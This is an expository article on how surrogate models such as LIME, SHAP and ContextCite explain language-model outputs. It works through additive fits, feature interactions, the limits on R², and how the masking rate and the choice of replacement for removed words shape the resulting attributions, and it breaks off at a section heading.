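# How Faithfully Can a Simple Surrogate Explain a Language Model?

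## How a surrogate explanation of a language model is built

A surrogate explanation uses a simple model to explain the behaviour of a more complicated one. To explain a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, an investigator sends it many inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the records. The language model is the *target model*, and the simple model is its *surrogate*. The surrogate's weights serve as the explanation, with a large weight on a word or sentence counting as evidence that this part of the input drove the output. A person must be able to read a surrogate used this way, whereas engineers who use surrogates as fast substitutes for slow simulations need only the predictions.

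Most of the strongest language models are proprietary, and outsiders reach them only through an interface that accepts text and returns text, as Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, point out. Even when a model is open to inspection, they add, its size and complexity hide how an output arises. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, put it more strongly: with billions or trillions of parameters, they hold, it is practically impossible to tell what knowledge any single parameter carries, so one has to study that knowledge through the model's answers. (Other researchers build language models whose own structure supplies the explanation, which makes a surrogate unnecessary.)

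A surrogate explanation is based on how the model responds when its input changes. Asking the model why it answered as it did would take less work, but Rezaee and colleagues object that this relies on the same process being examined, and that the reasons a model gives can sound right but be wrong.

### One film review, step by step

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the six-word film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. The target model classifies reviews as positive or negative.

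The investigator first splits the text into *features*, the parts that can vary. Here, each of the six words is a feature. For a long document, sentences or paragraphs are more practical.

The next step is to create *masks*, which are lists of zeros and ones with one entry per feature, where 1 keeps the word and 0 removes it. The mask 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 removes "never" and leaves "Her acting … fails to impress". Six words have $2^6 = 64$ possible masks, few enough to try them all. Some methods replace a removed word with a placeholder, and others delete it.

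The investigator then sends each masked text to the target model and reduces each answer to one number, the *output score*. The classifier returns a probability $p$ that the review is positive, and the usual score is the logit of that probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes about 2.9, and 0.05 becomes about −2.9. The conversion is useful because a logit, like the surrogate's weighted sum, can take any value. A surrogate that predicted probabilities directly might predict an impossible one, such as 1.3.

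Now there is a table of 64 masks and 64 scores, and the investigator fits the surrogate to it:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \phi_2 z_2 + \dots + \phi_6 z_6$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps word $i$ and 0 if not, and the fit chooses the $\phi$'s that minimize the sum of squared differences between $g(z)$ and the true scores. A surrogate of this form is *additive*, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each word. If every mask counts equally, the weight of "never", for example, is the average score over the 32 masks that keep "never" minus the average over the 32 that remove it.

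The last step is to read the weights as *feature attributions*, numbers meant to show how much each word contributed. Removing "never" from this review turns the score from positive to negative, so a positive weight on that word makes sense. But Kang and colleagues report that additive methods also give "fails" a positive weight, because a sum has no term for the pair "never fails".

A classifier already outputs a number, but a chatbot outputs text, so researchers must decide what to measure. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original response fixed and computes the probability the target model assigns to it after some of the source text is removed. If the probability drops sharply when one sentence is removed, the response depended on that sentence. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every closed service provides. For a target that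 returns only text, Rezaee and colleagues built a comparison method that has the model write a new answer to each masked prompt and scores how much the answer has degraded.

Longer inputs also make it impractical to try every mask. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, which allows about $3 \times 10^{29}$ masks. They drew 32 at random. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer masks than weights to estimate, so they used LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when only a few sentences matter, which was the case on the summarisation and question-answering tasks they examined. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies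 the same method to single tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a language model processes.

These weights are supposed to capture influence, good or bad. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, that sentence should get a high weight, even though it doesn't support the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, as opposed to the corroborative attribution that an ordinary citation provides.

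### One input or a whole task

The surrogates for the film review and the Antarctica question are *local*. Each describes how one output changes as parts of one input are removed or restored, so explaining a new review requires a new surrogate and new queries.

A *global* surrogate covers a whole task. Han and colleagues studied how language models estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They chose 20 risk factors, such as age, smoking status and blood pressure, and generated 20,000 simulated patients with varied values for each. They described every patient in sentences and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a risk estimate, ten times per patient because the models' answers to the same question varied. They then fitted one linear regression per model to its 200,000 pairs of patient and estimate. The features are named variables whose values differ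 from patient to patient, and nothing is masked. Each weight describes how much the estimated risk changes with, say, each extra year of age, across all the simulated patients.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observed in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can matter across a task but not in a particular case, or in a particular case but not across the task. A local surrogate that matches the model well around one input may therefore be a poor guide to the model's behavior on another. A global surrogate that matched the model everywhere would also be right about each case, but they considered finding one simple enough to read an open challenge.

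Rezaee and colleagues train one surrogate on many prompts and responses, then use it to train a second network that marks the influential sentences in any given prompt. The two together have about 181 million parameters, so nobody can read the surrogate's weights as reasons. People read the sentences marked by the second network instead.

### LIME and SHAP

Two methods from before the era of chatbots set the pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the target's inputs and outputs. For text, LIME removes words at random, queries the classifier, and fits a linear surrogate in which masked texts close to the original count for more:

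$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the target's score for the masked text, $g(z)$ is the surrogate's prediction, and $\pi(z)$ is a closeness weight that shrinks as more of the text is masked. LIME also limits how many words can have a nonzero weight in the surrogate, which keeps the explanation readable.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* (2025) applies LIME to a spam filter's classification of the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" and lists five masked versions of the comment. The filter's spam probability is 0.99 for the two versions that keep "channel!" and 0.17 for the three that drop it. A version's closeness weight is the share of the comment's seven pieces it keeps, so the weight is 0.86 with one piece missing and 0.57 with three missing. LIME gives "channel!" a weight of 6.18 and the other words it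 reports a weight of zero, as the five versions would suggest.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and five other explanation methods all used the same additive form and differed only in how they set the weights. They argued for using *Shapley values* as the weights, which were originally a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. A feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

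Suppose a target scores 0 when it sees neither of two sentences, 2 with sentence A alone, 1 with B alone, and 4 with both. If A arrives first, it adds 2. If it arrives second, it adds $4 - 1 = 3$. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. By the same reckoning B gets 1.5, and the two values sum to the full score of 4. For $n$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

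where $S$ runs over the sets of features that leave out feature $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee, who call the approach SHAP, proved that only these weights meet three conditions together. The weights add up to the target's actual output for the input being explained. An absent feature gets a weight of zero. If the target changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's weight does not fall.

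Averaging over every order is slow (six words already have 720), but Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear regression on masks gives the same values if the masks carry the right weights. A mask that keeps $k$ of $M$ features gets

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

For a six-word review, a mask that keeps one word or five words gets a weight of 1/6, and a mask that keeps three gets 1/36. LIME's closeness weights instead favour nearly complete text over nearly empty text. So two investigators can get the same outputs from the same model using the same masks, fit the same kind of sum, and still publish different attributions.

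SHAP can also explain a global surrogate's predictions for individuals. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the individual's value and the average. Han and colleagues applied SHAP to their regressions to show how much each risk factor contributed to a given patient's prediction. These values describe the regression, and so describe the language model only to the extent that the regression does.

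### Fidelity and faithfulness

How closely a surrogate's outputs match the target's, on a stated set of inputs, is its *fidelity*. The common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target's scores that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \bigl(f(z_j) - g(z_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \bigl(f(z_j) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the target's scores. Here are four masked versions of the film review, with invented scores:

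| Masked text | Target's score | Surrogate's prediction | Squared error | Squared distance of target from its average (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … never fails to impress | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Her acting never fails to … | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Her acting … to … | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Her … fails to … | −2 | −1 | 1 | 9 |

The squared errors sum to 4 and the squared distances to 20, so $R^2 = 1 - 4/20 = 0.8$. A perfect surrogate would score 1, and one that always predicted the average would score 0. A surrogate that predicted the right numbers in reverse order (−2, 0, 2 and 4) would score −3.

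The inputs used to compute $R^2$ matter as much as its value. On the first two rows alone, the same surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0 because it predicts 3 for both. It also gives the last two rows a single prediction, so its $R^2$ there is 0 too. Its $R^2$ of 0.8 on all four rows comes entirely from separating the favourable pair from the unfavourable pair. A flexible enough surrogate can match the model on the masks used to fit it and fail on others, so it also matters whether the test masks are new. Kang and colleagues test each of their surrogates on 10,000 random masks.

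*Faithfulness* is a different property, which an explanation has if it correctly identifies what drives the target's output. Someone might predict a bank's loan decisions very well from applicants' postcodes, even though the loan officers look only at income, because income and postcode are correlated. The prediction rule has high fidelity, but it is wrong as an explanation of how the bank decides.

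Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. Kang and colleagues define faithfulness as $R^2$, which is fidelity in the sense used here. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" interchangeably. Rezaee and colleagues use "fidelity" for a training objective that teaches the surrogate to recognise the target's style, and "faithfulness" for a test on the target itself. In that test, they prompt the target with only the sentences marked as influential, then with those sentences removed, and compare how much of the original answer remains. Readers therefore have to check what a high "faithfulness" score measures.

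Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized this loose vocabulary and distinguished both notions from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They also stated the assumption other researchers rely on to infer faithfulness from fidelity, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, a surrogate with perfect fidelity would also be a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg do not defend this assumption, and the postcode rule is a reason to doubt it.

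They want a way to tell for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. They do not expect perfect faithfulness, since anything simpler than the model must leave something out. For surrogates, they need to know when an investigator can treat the surrogate's weights as facts about the target model rather than only about the surrogate.

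## What an additive surrogate loses when features interact

An additive surrogate gives each feature one weight, which is right only if the feature contributes the same amount whatever else the input contains. A word's contribution often depends on the words around it. For example, "fails" makes a film review more negative on its own and more positive after "never". Features *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of another, and the number of features involved is the *order* of the interaction.

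*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), a statistics paper about models built from simple rules, gives a standard definition: two variables interact if the difference made by changing one of them depends on where the other stands. For two features that a mask keeps (1) or removes (0), this comes down to a subtraction:

$$I = \bigl[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\bigr] - \bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding the first feature when the second feature is present, and the second bracket is the effect of adding it when the second feature is absent. In a longer text, $I$ can change with the surrounding words, so two features interact unless $I$ is zero whatever the other words are. For continuous variables such as age and blood pressure, the counterpart of $I$ is the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$, the rate at which the slope along one variable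 changes as the other variable changes. The variables interact if this derivative is non-zero somewhere in the range of the data. It is 1 for the product $x_1 x_2$ and 0 for the sum $x_1 + x_2$. Third-order interactions require taking the difference or derivative a third time.

A surrogate with only straight-line terms can miss both curved effects of single features and interactions between features. The 2008 paper includes an artificial test in which eight variables drive the outcome, some through interactions, one through a wave-shaped effect of its own, and two along straight lines. A model with only straight-line terms had an error of 0.69, where 1 is the error of always guessing the median. Allowing curved effects of single variables reduced the error to 0.61, and allowing interactions reduced it further to 0.49. Masked features have no curvature to miss, because each has only two values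 and a straight line passes through any two points. The best additive surrogate of a masked text therefore errs only because of interactions, apart from random variation in the target's answers. A linear regression on named variables like age can miss curvature as well.

Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output score. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues asked language models to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The clinical formula multiplies factors for age, sex and creatinine (a substance measured in the blood), so on the original scale the effect of each factor depends on the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and they fitted their regression on that scale. They still estimated part of the creatinine effect separately for men and women, which amounts to adding one interaction by hand.

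### "Never fails", worked in full

Let $a$ be 1 if a mask keeps "never" and 0 if it doesn't, let $b$ do the same for "fails", and suppose that the target's score is

$$f(a,b) = -a - b + 3ab$$

Each word alone lowers the score from 0 to −1, and together they raise it to 1. The interaction $I$ is $(1 + 1) - (-1 - 0) = 3$.

Let all four masks count equally. With "never" the scores are −1 and 1, which average 0. Without it they are 0 and −1, which average −0.5. The additive weight of "never" is the difference, 0.5, and by symmetry "fails" gets 0.5 too. The average prediction has to equal the average score, −0.25, and this fixes the constant:

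$$g(a,b) = -0.75 + 0.5a + 0.5b$$

| Words kept | Target's score | Best additive fit | Target minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| "never" only | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| "fails" only | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| both | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The squared errors sum to 2.25 and the squared distances of the scores from their average sum to 2.75, so $R^2$ is $1 - 2.25/2.75$, or about 0.18, which is the highest value that any choice of weights can give.

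In the surrogate, adding "fails" raises the score by 0.5 in any context. In the target, adding "fails" lowers the score by 1 if "never" is absent and raises it by 2 if "never" is present. The surrogate's weight of 0.5 is the average of these two effects, but it is the wrong size in both contexts and has the wrong sign when "never" is absent.

Shapley values give the same 0.5 for each word. "Never" adds −1 when it arrives first and 2 when it arrives second, which averages to 0.5. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) describe the same arithmetic as splitting each pure interaction equally among its members. "Never" keeps its own effect of −1 and receives half of the 3 that the pair produces, so its value is $-1 + 3/2 = 0.5$. They object that an equal split ignores how an interaction builds up as the variables move from their starting values to their final ones. They report that, on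 a heart-disease dataset, the equal split gives cholesterol a positive contribution in a case where cholesterol held the score down. Their alternative divides each move into small steps. But a mask can only keep or remove a word, so each word moves in a single step, and in that case their method gives the equal split again.

The Shapley surrogate also fits worse than the least-squares surrogate, even though both give the features the same weights here. Lundberg and Lee give infinite weight to the empty and full masks, which forces the surrogate to match the target exactly on both and moves the constant from −0.75 to 0. The resulting surrogate, $0.5a + 0.5b$, misses by 1.5 on each of the other two masks. Its $R^2$ over all four masks is about −0.64, worse than always predicting the average.

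### The ceiling on R²

The same loss can be calculated for any number of features. Recode each feature as $s_i = +1$ if the mask keeps it and $s_i = -1$ if the mask removes it. For any set $T$ of features, multiply their codes together to get a *parity term* $s_T$, which is +1 if the mask removes an even number of the features in $T$ and −1 if it removes an odd number. Every function on masks is a weighted sum of parity terms, in exactly one way:

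$$f = \sum_{T} c_T\, s_T, \qquad c_T = \text{the average of } f \cdot s_T \text{ over all } 2^n \text{ masks}$$

This is the function's *Fourier expansion*. For the example it is

$$f = -0.25 + 0.25\,s_a + 0.25\,s_b + 0.75\,s_a s_b$$

*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expansion is a special case of functional ANOVA, an older statistical method that splits a function into parts due to single variables and parts due to their combinations. The two coincide under uniform masking, where all masks are equally likely.

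Under uniform masking, different parity terms are uncorrelated. Multiply any two of them and the result is another parity term, which is +1 on half of the masks and −1 on the other half, so it averages zero. The variance of $f$ is therefore the sum of the squares of all its coefficients except the constant. An additive surrogate contains a constant and the single-feature terms, and it has nothing with which to match the rest. The best it can do is copy the single-feature coefficients exactly, as Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, show by treating the fit as an orthogonal projection. Its $R^2$ is then

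$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\sum_{i} c_{\{i\}}^2}{\sum_{T \neq \varnothing} c_T^2}$$

which is the share of the variance that the single-feature terms carry. For "never fails" this is $0.125 / 0.6875$, or 0.18 again. Two years earlier, in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) had derived the corresponding formula for masks that keep each feature independently with any fixed probability, so the ceiling depends on the masking rate.

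More queries bring the estimated weights closer to the best additive fit, but that fit still has an $R^2$ of only 0.18. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) saw additive surrogates of real models level off in the same way as the number of masks grew. Too few queries can hide the problem. If an investigator scores the empty phrase, "never" alone and "fails" alone, but not the full phrase, the surrogate $-a - b$ fits those three scores perfectly ($R^2 = 1$). It then predicts −2 for the full phrase, where the target's score is 1.

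*Faith-Shap* (2022), a method for attributing effects to groups of features, treats an exact match as a system with one equation for every mask and one unknown for every feature, which generally has no solution. The six-word review gives 64 equations and seven unknowns, counting the constant. An additive surrogate therefore drops 57 of the 64 coefficients in the review's Fourier expansion, and how much this matters depends on how large those coefficients are.

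Here are the ceilings for some simple dependencies. In the rows about sentences, the score is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

| What the target's score depends on | Additive weight of each feature | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of three sentences are enough | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Either of two sentences is enough | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Both of two sentences are needed | 0.5 | 0.67 |
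| All three of three sentences are needed | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| "Never" and "fails", as above | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The second and third rows have the same weights and ceiling, and their surrogates differ only in their constants. A reader who sees only the weights therefore cannot tell whether two documents state the same fact or each hold half of an answer. Removing one document from the full text changes nothing in the first case but loses the answer in the second.

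When a target needs every one of $k$ sentences, the ceiling is $k/(2^k - 1)$, which is 0.43 for three sentences and 0.16 for five. Questions that need several facts at once are common in tests of language models. Kang and colleagues use HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, and say that each of their examples can be answered from at most three sentences. A real model's score won't switch on and off as cleanly as in the table, so 0.43 is only a rough guide to what an additive surrogate could reach on these questions.

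### Exclusive-or

The ceiling on an additive surrogate's faithfulness can fall to zero. For example, a target that handles negation perfectly might give +1 to a positive statement and −1 to a negative one. It would then score "It is not true that the film is not good" as +1 with both "nots" or neither, and −1 with exactly one, a condition logicians call *exclusive-or*.

In the Fourier expansion this target is $s_a s_b$. The constant and both single-feature coefficients are zero, because the scores average zero both with and without each "not". The best additive surrogate therefore predicts 0 for every mask and has an $R^2$ of 0. The Shapley values are also zero, because adding a "not" changes the score by −2 if it is added first and by +2 if it is added second. So both methods assign zero importance to each word, although removing either one reverses the target's answer.

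With three features, the two methods give different results. If the target is $s_a s_b s_c$, the additive weights under uniform masking are still all zero, but the score rises from −1 on the empty text to +1 on the full text, and the Shapley values must add up to that rise. Each feature gets 2/3. The conversion formulas of Butler and colleagues show that, in general, a feature's Shapley value includes a share of every odd-order parity term that contains the feature, and nothing from the even-order terms. A Shapley value may therefore include part of an interaction, but readers can't tell from the number alone which part, or which other features were involved.

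### Why running SHAP on the surrogate does not help

SHAP can seem to restore context to a linear surrogate because it explains individual cases. Han and colleagues described the contributions SHAP calculated for each patient as an insight that the language model cannot provide directly.

For a linear surrogate $g(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, SHAP's attributions follow the simple rule mentioned earlier:

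$$\phi_j = w_j\,\bigl(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j]\bigr)$$

To see why, we can start with every feature at its average and reveal the person's actual values one at a time. Revealing feature $j$ changes the prediction by $w_j$ times the difference between its actual value and its average. The features already revealed don't affect that change, because they are in separate terms of the sum. The change is therefore the same in every order, so averaging over orders has no effect. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, calls this "Linear SHAP Collapse" and points out that the attribution for one feature does not depend on the value of any other.

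The formula assumes that the features are independent or that SHAP treats them as independent. Some versions of SHAP instead estimate a missing feature from the known ones. In those versions, a person's attribution for age can depend on their blood pressure, but only because the two are correlated in the data. The attribution still contains no information about how the target combines them.

Thackshanaramana B illustrates interaction with an outcome that depends on the product of education and experience. Suppose a target's score is years of education times years of experience, the two are independent, and their averages are 12 and 10. Two people each have 16 years of education, but one has 20 years of experience and the other has none. Applied to the target itself, SHAP credits education with 60 points for the first person and 20 for the second. The best linear surrogate averages over experience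 and gives education a weight of 10, so SHAP applied to the surrogate credits education with $10 \times (16 - 12) = 40$ points for both. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) explains that attributions have an agreed definition for linear models, but once two features interact, nobody can measure the influence of one without fixing the other or averaging over it.

In the regression, age contributes the same amount for any two of Han and colleagues' simulated patients who are the same age, even if one smokes and has diabetes and the other has neither risk factor. If GPT-4 treats age as more dangerous for smokers, SHAP values computed from the regression cannot show it.

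No cleverer analysis of the surrogate would reveal it either, because different targets can have the same surrogate. Take the "never fails" function and reverse the sign of its interaction term:

$$f' = -0.25 + 0.25\,s_a + 0.25\,s_b - 0.75\,s_a s_b$$

In this target, adding "never" raises the score by 2 when "fails" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "fails" is present, the opposite of the original pattern. Yet the best additive surrogate is still $-0.75 + 0.5a + 0.5b$, and its $R^2$ is still 0.18. Anything computed from the surrogate alone, including SHAP values, is therefore the same for both targets. An investigator needs the targets' own scores to distinguish them.

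### When a sum is good enough

The advantage of additive summaries is that people can read them. Lundberg and Lee start from the observation that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler stand-in. An additive summary of a six-word review has six weights, which fit on one line, instead of the 64 coefficients needed to cover every interaction. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues build surrogates that keep interactions, but both groups concede that interactions are harder to understand. Han and colleagues chose linear regression because it is simple and easy to interpret. They judged it sufficient for their medical topics but allowed that other topics may need something more elaborate.

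An additive surrogate sometimes loses very little. Ferrere and colleagues fitted short expansions to models trained on tabular data, none of them language models. An additive expansion reproduced a mushroom classifier with an $R^2$ of 1.00, because one feature dominated its decisions, and a chess endgame classifier with an $R^2$ of 0.90. On measurements of a fluorescent protein, the additive expansion reached 0.97 for a model made of decision trees but only 0.72 for a neural network trained on the same data. The neural network predicted better, and Ferrere and colleagues suggest that the trees had probably learned only simple additive effects. For another protein, even an expansion that included pairs of features reached only 0.66 for both kinds of model. So an investigator can't infer from the task alone that an additive surrogate will be faithful. That depends on what the model has learned,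 and the surrogate may miss more of a more capable model.

For uniform masking, the condition for a good additive fit is exact. The best additive surrogate reaches an $R^2$ of at least $r$ if and only if

$$\sum_{|T| \ge 2} c_T^2 \;\le\; (1 - r) \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} c_T^2$$

Interactions of all orders together may carry at most a share $1 - r$ of the variance, so a perfect fit requires every interaction to be zero. When features are correlated, as they usually are in real datasets, the parity terms overlap and their squares no longer add up to the variance. An investigator then has to fit the best sum and measure its $R^2$ directly.

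Trusting the sign of a particular weight takes a separate condition. The effect of adding feature $i$ to a text is

$$2c_{\{i\}} + 2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \ge 2} c_T\, s_{T \setminus \{i\}}$$

The first part is the feature's additive weight, and the second changes with the context. The weight has the right sign in every context only if the first part is always larger in magnitude than the second, which is guaranteed when $|c_{\{i\}}|$ exceeds the sum of $|c_T|$ over all interactions that include the feature. For "never", the effect is 0.5 plus or minus 1.5, so the condition fails. With only an additive surrogate, an investigator can check the condition on $R^2$ by scoring new masks, but the condition on signs involves coefficients that the surrogate leaves out.

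## How the choice of inputs and output score shapes the surrogate

In the worked example, "never" got an additive weight of 0.5 because all four masks counted equally. A different choice of masks would have given it a different weight in the same target, possibly with the opposite sign.

### How much of the text to remove

Take the same score, $f(a,b) = -a - b + 3ab$, and keep each word independently with probability $p$. The best additive weight for "never" still averages its two effects, −1 without "fails" and 2 with it, but "fails" is now present in a share $p$ of the masked texts:

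$$(1-p)\times(-1) + p\times 2 = -1 + 3p$$

Marichal and Mathonet give the general formula for any number of features.

| Chance of keeping each word | Additive weight of "never" | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.18 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.88 |

The weight changes sign at one third, but R² does not reveal the change. The fits at 0.2 and 0.5 have the same R², yet their weights have opposite signs. The fits at 0.1 and 0.9 both have a much higher R², and their weights differ even more.

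Each of these weights is the correct average for the texts used to fit it. As $p$ approaches 1, the weight approaches 2, the effect of deleting "never" from the intact phrase. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches −1, the effect of adding "never" to an empty text. A Shapley value averages over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, which gives 0.5 again. Someone who asks why a model gave this particular review a high score probably cares about texts close to the review, which calls for a high $p$. But at $p = 0.9$, 81% of the masks keep both words and only 1% drop both, so most queries add little information.

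The 3 in $-1 + 3p$ is the interaction between the two words, and without it the weight would be the same at every masking rate. An investigator can therefore test for interactions with little extra compute by fitting the surrogate at two masking rates and comparing the weights. If a weight changes by more than sampling error, there is an interaction, but interactions with opposite signs can cancel, so an unchanged weight doesn't rule them out.

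Cohen-Wang and colleagues use $p = 0.5$ as their standard for fitting, and Kang and colleagues use it for testing. In a long document, this produces masks that are far from the full text the user supplied. With 98 sentences, a random mask keeps 49 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the full document lies about ten standard deviations from that average. An R² measured on such masks therefore describes the target's behavior on documents with about half their sentences missing.

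LIME controls closeness in a different way. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, it first draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. It gives a text with a share $t$ of its words missing the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. At the default width of 0.25, a text with half its words missing counts about half as much as an intact one. At a width of 0.1, it counts about a seventieth as much. Widening the neighbourhood therefore works much like lowering $p$.

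Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" in one explanation was negative when LIME's kernel width was near 0.1 and positive when it was above 0.2. They proved that LIME's weights converge to fixed values as the number of queries grows, but those values depend on the width, so more queries would not resolve whether the weight is positive or negative. They knew of no principled way to choose the width and found the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The problem disappears for very simple targets. If the target only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0.

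LIME's standard text version deletes all copies of a word together. In "It is not true that the film is not good", it would remove both copies of "not" or neither. A target model that handles negation perfectly gives the same score either way, so LIME's explanation would show that "not" has no effect.

Another way to stay close to the original text is to limit how many parts a mask may remove at once. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* with C-LIME, a variant of LIME. To compare C-LIME with the SHAP software's default method for text, they removed the words each method ranked highest, up to a fifth of the text, and measured how far the output score fell. C-LIME did better on all five pairings of model and dataset. However, C-LIME fits its surrogate close to the full text, and the test stays close to it too, so the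 result gives little evidence about which method better describes the target on heavily cut texts.

### What to put in a removed word's place

Masked text can also be unlike the target's usual input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a classifier trained to classify single words as positive or negative. An investigator explains it by replacing each word with a placeholder, so every explanation depends on the classifier's score for the placeholder. Because the placeholder never appeared in the training data, that score depends largely on the random starting values and the training settings.

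Earlier critics had objected that when replacing words lowers a model's confidence, nobody can tell whether the cause is lost information or a strange input. Hase and colleagues reject this objection for a single trained model, because the investigator changed the prediction by replacing the words. They object instead that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On this view, a surrogate can match the target perfectly on masked texts and still describe behaviour that readers don't care about.

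Strange inputs can also push the target in a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show an image classifier that correctly finds a brain tumour but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. They studied the same bias in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, by replacing words in medical exam questions with a placeholder. The severity of the bias depends strongly on the share of the input removed. If each placeholder lowers the film review's score by 0.1 whatever word it replaces, every word's weight in an additive surrogate rises by 0.1, including the weight of "to".

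An investigator who can only send text to the target has three main options:

- **Deletion** turns the review into "Her acting fails to impress", which is fluent and means the opposite. Deleting other words leaves broken sentences.
- **Blanking** leaves a visible gap before "fails", and a capable model may guess that the missing word was "never".
- **Rewriting** has another language model fill the gap. The result reads naturally, but the new word may be "rarely", which hides the effect of "never", or "always", which adds an effect of its own.

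Each option compares "never" with a different alternative, so the three can give it different weights even when the masks and the target are the same.

Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, by removing random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell least with a special mask token and with an attention mask, a setting inside the model that stops it from reading the word. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the attention mask did. Rewriting was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues took lower accuracy as a sign that the text was less familiar to the model. That inference is weakest for rewriting, since a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by changing what the sentence means. The mask token's good result may not carry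 over to chatbots, because BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in that token.

Using an attention mask requires access to the model's internals, and the mask's effect depends on where the investigator applies it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compares deleting a word before the model encodes the sentence with masking it afterwards. The results of the two methods agreed moderately on the strength of the sentiment but only weakly on class probabilities. After encoding, the representations of neighbouring words already contain information about the masked word. Placeholders for images have a similar flaw. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, points out that black pixels still carry information.

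Hase and colleagues made masked text familiar to the model by adding masked copies of the inputs to its training data. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average. But this training produces a new model, and the explanation applies to that model rather than the original. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and correct its output scores, with a separate correction for each masking rate. They fit the correction so that predictions on masked text agree with the prediction on the full text. This goal is slightly odd, because a model should change its prediction when the evidence for it is removed. But the correction doesn't depend on which words are missing, so it mostly removes the average bias that masking introduces. It also needs scores that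 some closed services don't provide.

These difficulties shrink as the features get larger. Deleting a whole retrieved document is much safer than deleting a word, because a prompt with four documents instead of five is still a normal prompt.

### Reducing a long answer to one number

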